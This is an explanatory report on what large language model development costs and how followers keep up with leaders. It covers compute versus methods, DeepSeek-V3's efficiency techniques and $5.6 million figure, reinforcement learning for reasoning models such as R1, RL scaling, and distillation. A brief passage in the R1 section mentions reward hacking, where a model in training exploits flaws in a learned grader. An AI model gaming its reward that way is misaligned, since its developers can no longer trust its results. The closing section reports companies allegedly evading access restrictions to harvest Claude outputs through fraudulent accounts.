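Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of a model's performance comes from compute, how much from methods the whole field shares, and how much from methods particular to one developer.

Their data covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. The measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, with scores corrected for guessing. They calculated each model's training compute from its parameters and tokens, and fitted this equation:

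ln(score/(1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures what one company does better than others in every period, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

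Dividing any other term by β, which is 0.79, shows how much compute would have the same effect. The term for the last period is 0.69 higher than for the first, so switching from the first period's methods to the last period's had the same effect as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

| Comparison | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|
| Shared methods, late 2024 and early 2025 against late 2022 to 2023 | 7.5-fold |
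| Most efficient developer against the group of small developers | 61-fold |
| Models from one developer, 90th against 10th percentile | 41-fold |
| Actual growth in compute of the top-scoring model | nearly 5,000-fold |

The shared gain is about 3.5-fold a year, in line with the earlier estimates. But the regression's term for the middle period is as high as its term for the last, which implies no shared progress after the middle of 2024. This may be noise, since there are only three periods.

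Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest developer factors, at around 60. DeepSeek had the lowest of the ten companies with their own term, at 2.3, which is surprising given its reputation for efficiency. Its estimate is uncertain enough that it may have had no advantage. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and the use of stronger "teacher" models as part of a developer's "secret sauce". Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text, and a small model's compute total leaves out the compute used for the larger model that helped to train it. Some of the 61-fold advantage therefore probably comes from compute used for larger models.

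Compute mattered most at the frontier. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period's data, scored 2.5 points of log-odds higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the first period's. Extra compute contributed 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models, which reduced the gain by 1.3.

The 5,000-fold growth behind this result is doubtful because it depends on an outside guess, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, that GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 FLOP. That is about eight times as much as Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. The growth is also measured from Llama 2, which was not the best model of its time, since GPT-4 was already out. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so if GPT-4.5 took no more than Grok 4, frontier compute grew at most 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. By the study's own equation, that growth would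 add 1.1 points, compared with 0.7 for shared progress, so compute would still contribute more, but not by much.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any of the LifeArchitect.ai guesses, and compute remained the main source of progress in frontier models. They left out reasoning models, and including them would have made compute somewhat less dominant.

Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute the main developers needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally, so a follower that knew only the shared methods would have needed roughly a seventh or an eighth of the original compute.

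For followers, the size of these differences between developers matters at least as much as the average rate of progress. In the earlier example, the rival had methods as good as the leader's, always spent a tenth as much, and stayed 14 months behind. If the rival's methods were ten times as efficient as the leader's, it would catch up. If the leader's methods were ten times as efficient as the rival's, the delay would double to 28 months. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer without superior access to compute is unlikely to stay at the top, but can do very well a little below it.

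### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an unusually cheap training run in more detail than is typical. Three of the methods it describes account for much of the saving, in either training or using the model.

**Mixture-of-experts.** Each Transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many small ones called experts. In DeepSeek-V3, a router scores 256 experts for each token by comparing the token's internal representation with a vector for each expert. It sends the token to the eight highest-scoring experts, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Every token also goes through a shared expert.

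V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many, but it would also have produced a better model, so the saving at a given level of capability is smaller. Based on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts at about twofold.

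One practical problem with this design is that if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering it after any training step in which the expert was overloaded and raising it after any step in which the expert was underused. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

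The other problem is that tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. Without countermeasures, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek trained on H800s, which have slower connections than H100s. The American export rules of 2022 barred Nvidia from selling H100s in China but allowed H800s until a revision in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also scheduled the work so that the chips computed one piece while the data for another was moving, which avoided most of the delay.

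**Compressed attention memory.** When a model writes text, it looks back at every earlier token. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which helps decide how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries its content. This key-value cache takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation. V3 compresses each token's representation into a much shorter list and stores only that list and a small key that records the token's position. It calculates the full keys and values from the short list when it needs them. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this makes the cache up to 93.3% smaller. The saving comes mainly when the model is in use, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, where the model has to write out its attempts.

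In 8-bit training, rounding errors are a constant risk because an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. The standard approach scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest one just fits, but a single extreme value then pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek split the tables into groups of 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and 128 by 128 for the parameters. It scaled each group separately, so an extreme value affects only the numbers in its own group.

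Errors also build up when a chip adds many products. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision while adding 8-bit products, and in a test with 4,096 terms the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the attention calculations and the router, at higher precision. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

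### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek's sum multiplies the GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so pre-training took about 54 days. The figures are consistent, since doing 3.3×10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million GPU-hours means each chip ran at about 35% of its 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found the GPU-hours, if anything, high for a model of this design. Outsiders can't check the number of tokens, but it is normal for a model of this size.

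The sum covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", which are tests that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The sum also excludes the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $70 million at the H100's launch price. V3's post-training used material from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose development presumably took far more than the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training.

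### The reaction of January 2025

The report appeared in December 2024 and drew little attention outside the industry. In January, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and a free assistant that overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee report in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value* that this was the largest one-day loss of market value for any Wall Street stock, more than double the previous record. The Nasdaq fell by 3.1%, and shares in Vistra, a power company that investors had expected to sell electricity to data centres, fell by 28%.

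The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment". Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, explained the fear behind the share sales, which was that the world might need fewer chips, less power and fewer large data centres if DeepSeek really had a better method. Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank wrote that DeepSeek was raising doubts about whether bigger is better, but he expected people to use AI more as it became cheaper.

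Much of the shock came from comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with other companies' whole budgets. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much as the V3 run, and that running them cost another $944 million. By the same estimate, DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with its parent, High-Flyer, and used for trading and research as well as training.

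### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued that the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 was in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling roughly fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the best American models of a year earlier by a factor of perhaps two in compute. Together, these two factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than those models.

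The argument slightly favors Amodei's side. By his account, V3 matched American models that were only seven to ten months older. Over that time, a fourfold yearly fall in cost and the factor of two would together make training 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper. V3 was on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, and ahead of it if Sonnet cost more. Amodei said only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. He also runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, a case that a cheap Chinese breakthrough might have seemed to weaken. But independent estimates of the trend are similar to his.

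Renting the chips for GPT-4's final training run would have cost $78 million by Stanford HAI's estimate, 14 times V3's cost on the same basis. V3 took about a sixth as many operations, thanks to better algorithms and data, and each operation cost a little under half as much, thanks to newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic. The cost fell by a factor of about 4.5 a year over 21 months. This understates the progress, since V3 was also the better model. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, though it scored lower on factual knowledge in English. Amodei thought Sonnet was still much better at real-world coding.

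DeepSeek's saving was large, though it followed the trend. Amodei credited the company with real innovations, especially in the key-value cache and in pushing mixture-of-experts further than anyone had before. He thought the difference this time was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

Cheaper training did not reduce the leading companies' demand for chips, though investors had feared it would. OpenAI's spending on cloud computing more than doubled in 2025. Amodei had predicted this, reasoning that better models are so valuable to companies that they put every saving into building them. Pilz, Heim and Brown had described this "performance effect" in 2023.

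Matsuoka projects that the cost gap between training a frontier model and matching the previous frontier will keep widening. In these projections, a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion to $38 billion in 2030. Over the same period, the cost of matching the previous frontier by building on an open-weight model falls from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. These figures assume that frontier compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that someone keeps releasing good open-weight models.

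In November 2025, reports put the cost of training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, less than the figure for DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). DeepSeek published the GPU-hours and tokens behind its figure, so others could check the arithmetic. Moonshot never endorsed the $4.6 million figure, so it is much weaker evidence of what a model near the frontier costs.

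## Did reasoning models lower the cost of reaching the frontier?

Reasoning models lowered the cost for a few months, because developers could greatly improve a pre-trained model for a small extra sum. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on many tests four months after OpenAI announced o1, and the reinforcement learning (RL) behind R1 cost about $294,000. Leading developers then increased their spending on RL so quickly that by July 2025 xAI described its own RL as on the scale of pre-training.

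### How developers train a reasoning model

The developer takes a pre-trained model that can already solve some hard problems and trains it with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Because the answers are known, a program can grade the model's attempts, and nobody has to write out examples of good reasoning.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they gave DeepSeek-V3's base model problems in maths, programming and logic. Each attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format. They graded programs by running them against test cases. They avoided using a neural network to grade these problems because a model in long training tends to find and exploit flaws in such a grader, which is known as reward hacking.

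DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method before it used a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would score. An attempt counted as good if it beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second model, which saves memory and computation, and compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

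advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, the number DeepSeek used. Four are right and get a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the right attempts and lowers the probability of the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages.

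| Right attempts out of 16 | Mean reward | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. But if all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of RL works only on problems that the model solves some of the time, so it needs a good base model and problems of the right difficulty.

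The full method also limits how much the model can change at once. It caps the benefit from making any piece of text more likely in a single update, and it penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

DeepSeek first trained a research model, R1-Zero, with RL alone. The model wrote 512 answers per training step, or about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and the answers' length and accuracy both jumped.

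### From o1 to R1

OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which it published on 12 September 2024, announced that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and exceeded PhD-level accuracy on a set of science questions. It credited these results to large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to the new method rather than to much more training compute.

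Other companies soon developed their own reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI's lead was longer than these dates suggest, since it had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

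R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples before applying RL. It then had the resulting model attempt many more problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, and added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. It trained the base model on this collection and finished with a second round of RL.

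The table shows R1's results beside those of V3 and the December 2024 version of o1. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | What it covers | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest maths | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Contest maths | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces rating | Contest programming | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
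| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Factual knowledge | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was about as good as o1 at maths and contest programming, and worse at science, code editing and recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so differences of a point or two mean little. RL helped most where a program could check the answer. It doubled the AIME score but added only five points on SimpleQA, where a model mostly depends on what it learned in pre-training.

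### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek published R1's cost later in 2025, when *Nature* printed a revised version of the paper. The company had used 147,000 hours of H800 chip time, which it priced at $2 an hour, for a total of $294,000. Of that, $202,000 went on R1-Zero, $82,000 on R1 itself, and $10,000 on creating training examples.

News reports presented $294,000 as the cost of the model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* contrasted it with much higher figures for American rivals. But Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model. Reinforcement learning added around 5% to V3's cost, bringing the total to just under $5.9 million. That total still excludes V3's research costs and R1's trial runs, which DeepSeek did on a smaller model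 with older chips.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with a speculative 4×10²⁵ for o1. For the o1 estimate, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that RL added little compute. The tenfold gap therefore comes almost entirely from the base models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for either GPT-4o or o1. The gap is consistent with the evidence that V3 took little compute for its quality, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek's RL was more efficient than OpenAI's.

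The figure for R1 may also be slightly too high. Before DeepSeek disclosed its costs, Ege Erdil estimated that R1's RL took 6×10²³ FLOP, cost $1 million and generated about 2 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. With DeepSeek's settings, R1-Zero would have generated only about 210 billion tokens even if every attempt had reached the length limit, and R1's own training used less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, so the RL cost even less than Erdil had estimated.

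Similarly, *MiniMax-M1* (June 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which would have cost $534,700 to rent. M1 scored higher than DeepSeek's R1 on AIME 2024 (86.0% to 79.8%) and SWE-bench Verified (56.0% to 49.2%), but slightly lower on GPQA Diamond.

The $534,700 also excludes an earlier stage, in which MiniMax trained its existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, with a heavy emphasis on science, code and reasoning. M1 uses 45.9 billion parameters per token, so this stage took about 2×10²⁴ operations. At V3's cost per operation, it would have cost about $3.3 million, six times as much as the RL. The RL cost was only about 0.4% of the $141 million that Denain and Wu counted for MiniMax's R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

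MiniMax spent some of the difference finding out why training failed. At first M1's rewards did not rise. Engineers checked the model layer by layer and found that the software for generating text and the software for training gave slightly different probabilities for the same words. Using higher precision in the last layer solved the problem. A company that reads about the fix can apply it almost for free, without paying for the search as MiniMax did.

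### Why RL was cheap at first

RL relied mostly on abilities the base model already had. Guo and colleagues think that pre-trained models have a lot of latent reasoning ability, and that V3 had been trained on so much maths and code that it could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Nvidia first trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's outputs, then used 140,000 H100-hours for RL, less than 1% of the computing used to train its base model.

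The method was also new, so developers hadn't yet made even the cheap improvements. In OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts, maths scores rose by roughly the same amount each time developers multiplied RL compute by the same factor. The first few of these increases cost almost nothing. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", but that companies were working to increase RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

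Suppose that pre-training costs $100 million and RL costs $1 million. Each tenfold increase in RL brings roughly the same large improvement, but the increases get more expensive. The first raises the total cost from $101 million to $110 million, the second raises it to $200 million, and the third to $1.1 billion.

### How fast the bill grew

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and reported that it used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI thinks the figure almost certainly refers to RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart already solves a quarter of the AIME problems with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. No model could do that with so little training in total.

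At that pace, RL would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year.

xAI seems to have got there quickly. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company wrote that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of any earlier run. It had also made the training six times as efficient and collected checkable problems from many fields beyond maths and code. If RL accounted for half of Grok 4's estimated $490 million, it cost about 800 times as much as R1's, only six months later.

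That share is uncertain, because xAI gave no figures for operations or dollars. It also fits poorly with the estimates for the whole run, which imply that the chips averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak. Denain and Wu assume at most 20% of peak for RL in their main text. If half the GPU-hours had gone to RL at that rate, pre-training would have had to average an unrealistic 94%. Either RL took up less of the run than xAI's wording suggests, or xAI used lower precision, or one of the estimates is wrong. Even if RL accounted for only a tenth of Grok 4's cost, it would have cost more than 150 times as much as R1's RL.

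M1 shows that keeping up on a small RL budget had become harder. By June 2025, MiniMax had spent nearly twice as much on RL as DeepSeek, but in its own comparison M1 trailed o3 by 13 points on both GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Part of that gap may come from o3's base model, whose training OpenAI has not described.

### Does more RL keep helping?

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta and several universities, tested how far the gains continue. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly for experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. At $2 an hour, DeepSeek's rate for older hardware, that would cost over $800,000, nearly three times as much as R1's RL.

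They first changed one part of the training method at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and repeated it at 16,000 GPU-hours, reversing one choice in each run to see whether it still mattered. Every 100 steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 maths problems that they had kept out of the training, with 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

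R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, for example, the model gets half the possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times.

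In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. Such predictions make RL less risky, because a developer can stop an unpromising run early and compare methods by their predicted ceilings. Small-scale results alone can mislead, since some methods that looked better at small scale did worse at large scale. ScaleRL's ceiling was 61% on the test problems, higher than those of the recipes from DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. MiniMax's precision fix alone raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early test.

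The ceiling makes it harder to reach the frontier through RL on a cheap model. It applies to a fixed model and set of problems, and most of the ways Khatri and colleagues found to raise it cost more. Longer reasoning slowed progress at first but led to a better final result. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, passed the small model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute, but that figure excludes the cost of pre-training Scout. The study covered mainly maths and used models much smaller than those at the frontier, so the exact curves may not hold for other tasks or for frontier models.

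RL's share of the compute in 2026 training runs is uncertain. RL began at around 1% of pre-training compute in September 2024. Even if RL compute had grown only tenfold a year, far more slowly than it did from o1 to o3, it would have reached the 2024 level of pre-training by September 2026. The evidence about followers is indirect. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that they would probably still have to do large-scale RL themselves, because copying a stronger model's answers doesn't replace a model's own trial and error. They would also have to build the environments their models practise in.

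### Why longer answers became a cost of their own

A reasoning model is more expensive to use because it writes so much before it answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion for R1. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 7.4×10¹⁴ operations, so 4.4 billion such answers would use as much compute as V3's pre-training. If 100 million people asked five questions a day, R1 would use that much compute in nine days. With ordinary answers of 500 tokens, it would take about six months.

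These figures leave out attention, which in a standard design requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. In seven of every eight layers of M1, MiniMax replaced standard attention with a form that requires less computation. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs a quarter as many operations as R1 to write 100,000 tokens.

Developers can also improve results by having the model answer several times. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers, at 16 times the cost. xAI sold a version of Grok 4, called Heavy, that worked on several hypotheses in parallel. Making each answer longer had a smaller effect for MiniMax's M1. When MiniMax continued the RL while raising the limit on answer length from 40,000 tokens to 80,000, M1's AIME score rose by 2.7 points and its SWE-bench score by 0.4.

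Customers pay for the answers they receive, so a company with enough revenue can cover this cost. The attempts a model writes during RL bring in no revenue, and MiniMax notes that writing them is often the main bottleneck in training. Attempts also become more expensive as the model improves. Problems that have become easy stop producing any advantage in GRPO, so the developer has to find harder ones, which take longer to attempt and often longer to check. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because testing each attempt took too long. MiniMax used such tasks, but had to build an isolated environment where the model's code could run.

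A developer with few chips therefore has to divide them between serving customers, generating attempts and running experiments. When R1 came out, generating attempts took only 512 chips for less than two weeks. Matching o1 is still cheap, because DeepSeek has published both the method and a base model to apply it to. But within about six months of R1, the leaders had applied the same method with far more compute, so reaching the frontier through RL was no longer cheap.

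## How much do followers depend on the leaders' work?

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can try to catch up in three ways. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train its models on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI judged that these approaches probably narrow the gap but don't close it, and that distillation helps the most.

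The tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method reduces the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

### Inventing and copying methods

Scarce chips give a developer a strong reason to look for savings. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on fundamental research and efficiency (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Such research can produce techniques like DeepSeek's compressed attention memory and GRPO. A small developer can also gamble on an unusual design, since a failed run costs it much less than it would cost a leader.

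But finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some of the most valuable ideas save more compute as models grow. The leaders can also pay more for talent. By Ho's figures, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The modern Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Ho concedes that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, but still thinks that, if anything, the leaders will find new methods faster. The leaders can also use any compute-saving method that DeepSeek publishes.

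Copying a system takes fewer resources than inventing one because the follower already knows that the idea works. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example from outside language models. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and may have used half as much compute.

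Copying also takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. In the earlier example, the leader's effective training compute grows 7.2-fold a year, so it would grow by 64% in those three months. Copying hasn't let followers skip most of the research either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs. The leaders also learn from their rivals, by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Ho therefore doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference.

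### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model on all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to the next token. If the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60% and "nurse" 30%, the student learns both numbers, which carry more information than the single word the teacher writes. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they fine-tune the student to reproduce it. Most people now call both methods distillation.

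Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or if an open model's licence permits it.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four ways to use a teacher model to train another model: writing new training data, supplying step-by-step reasoning, cleaning existing data, and grading the other model's attempts during RL. Imitating the teacher also makes a model's later RL more productive, because the model can learn by trial and error only from problems it sometimes solves.

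### How much distillation saves

DeepSeek provided the clearest public test when it fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples contained around 4 billion tokens in total. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
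| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter model came within about ten points of R1 on every test. Imitating a stronger model also worked far better at that size than RL alone, which brought the same base model to 47.0% on AIME, according to DeepSeek.

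The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability in science. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Ho finds that the saving in pre-training compute also varies widely, from several-fold on GPQA to at least a hundredfold on MATH. These results are too different to give a general figure, and neither test covers long software projects or knowledge of obscure facts.

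In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data. They chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and collected reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because the researchers also made it keep reasoning when it would have stopped early. The test has only 30 problems, so the improvement is nine more right answers. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better, which suggests that the examples mainly brought out abilities the model already had.

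The $14 excludes nearly all the spending that made the result possible. Alibaba had pre-trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5×10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Google had paid to develop the teacher. The experiment shows that adding contest-style reasoning to a good model can be almost free, but it tested only maths and science questions.

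Broader comparisons show smaller savings. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. For models of equal size, that means about a sixth of the pre-training operations. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The token count also leaves out the compute that the teacher models used.

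OpenAI's small models are another rough guide to how much distillation can achieve. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts, a weakness that short conversations may not reveal.

Ho tentatively concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. In the earlier example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget stays 14 months behind. If distillation reduced the rival's compute needs threefold but didn't help the leader, the delay would fall to about seven months. A sixfold reduction would bring it down to about three.

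### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and get around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid such training. It linked the accounts to the three companies through network addresses and request data, and in some cases evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting outputs, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within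 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic sent US senators a letter that added Alibaba to the companies it accused of distilling Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the letter described nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, the list in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had grown to seven companies.

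| Developer | Exchanges in February's report | Exchanges in September's report | Period of September's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |
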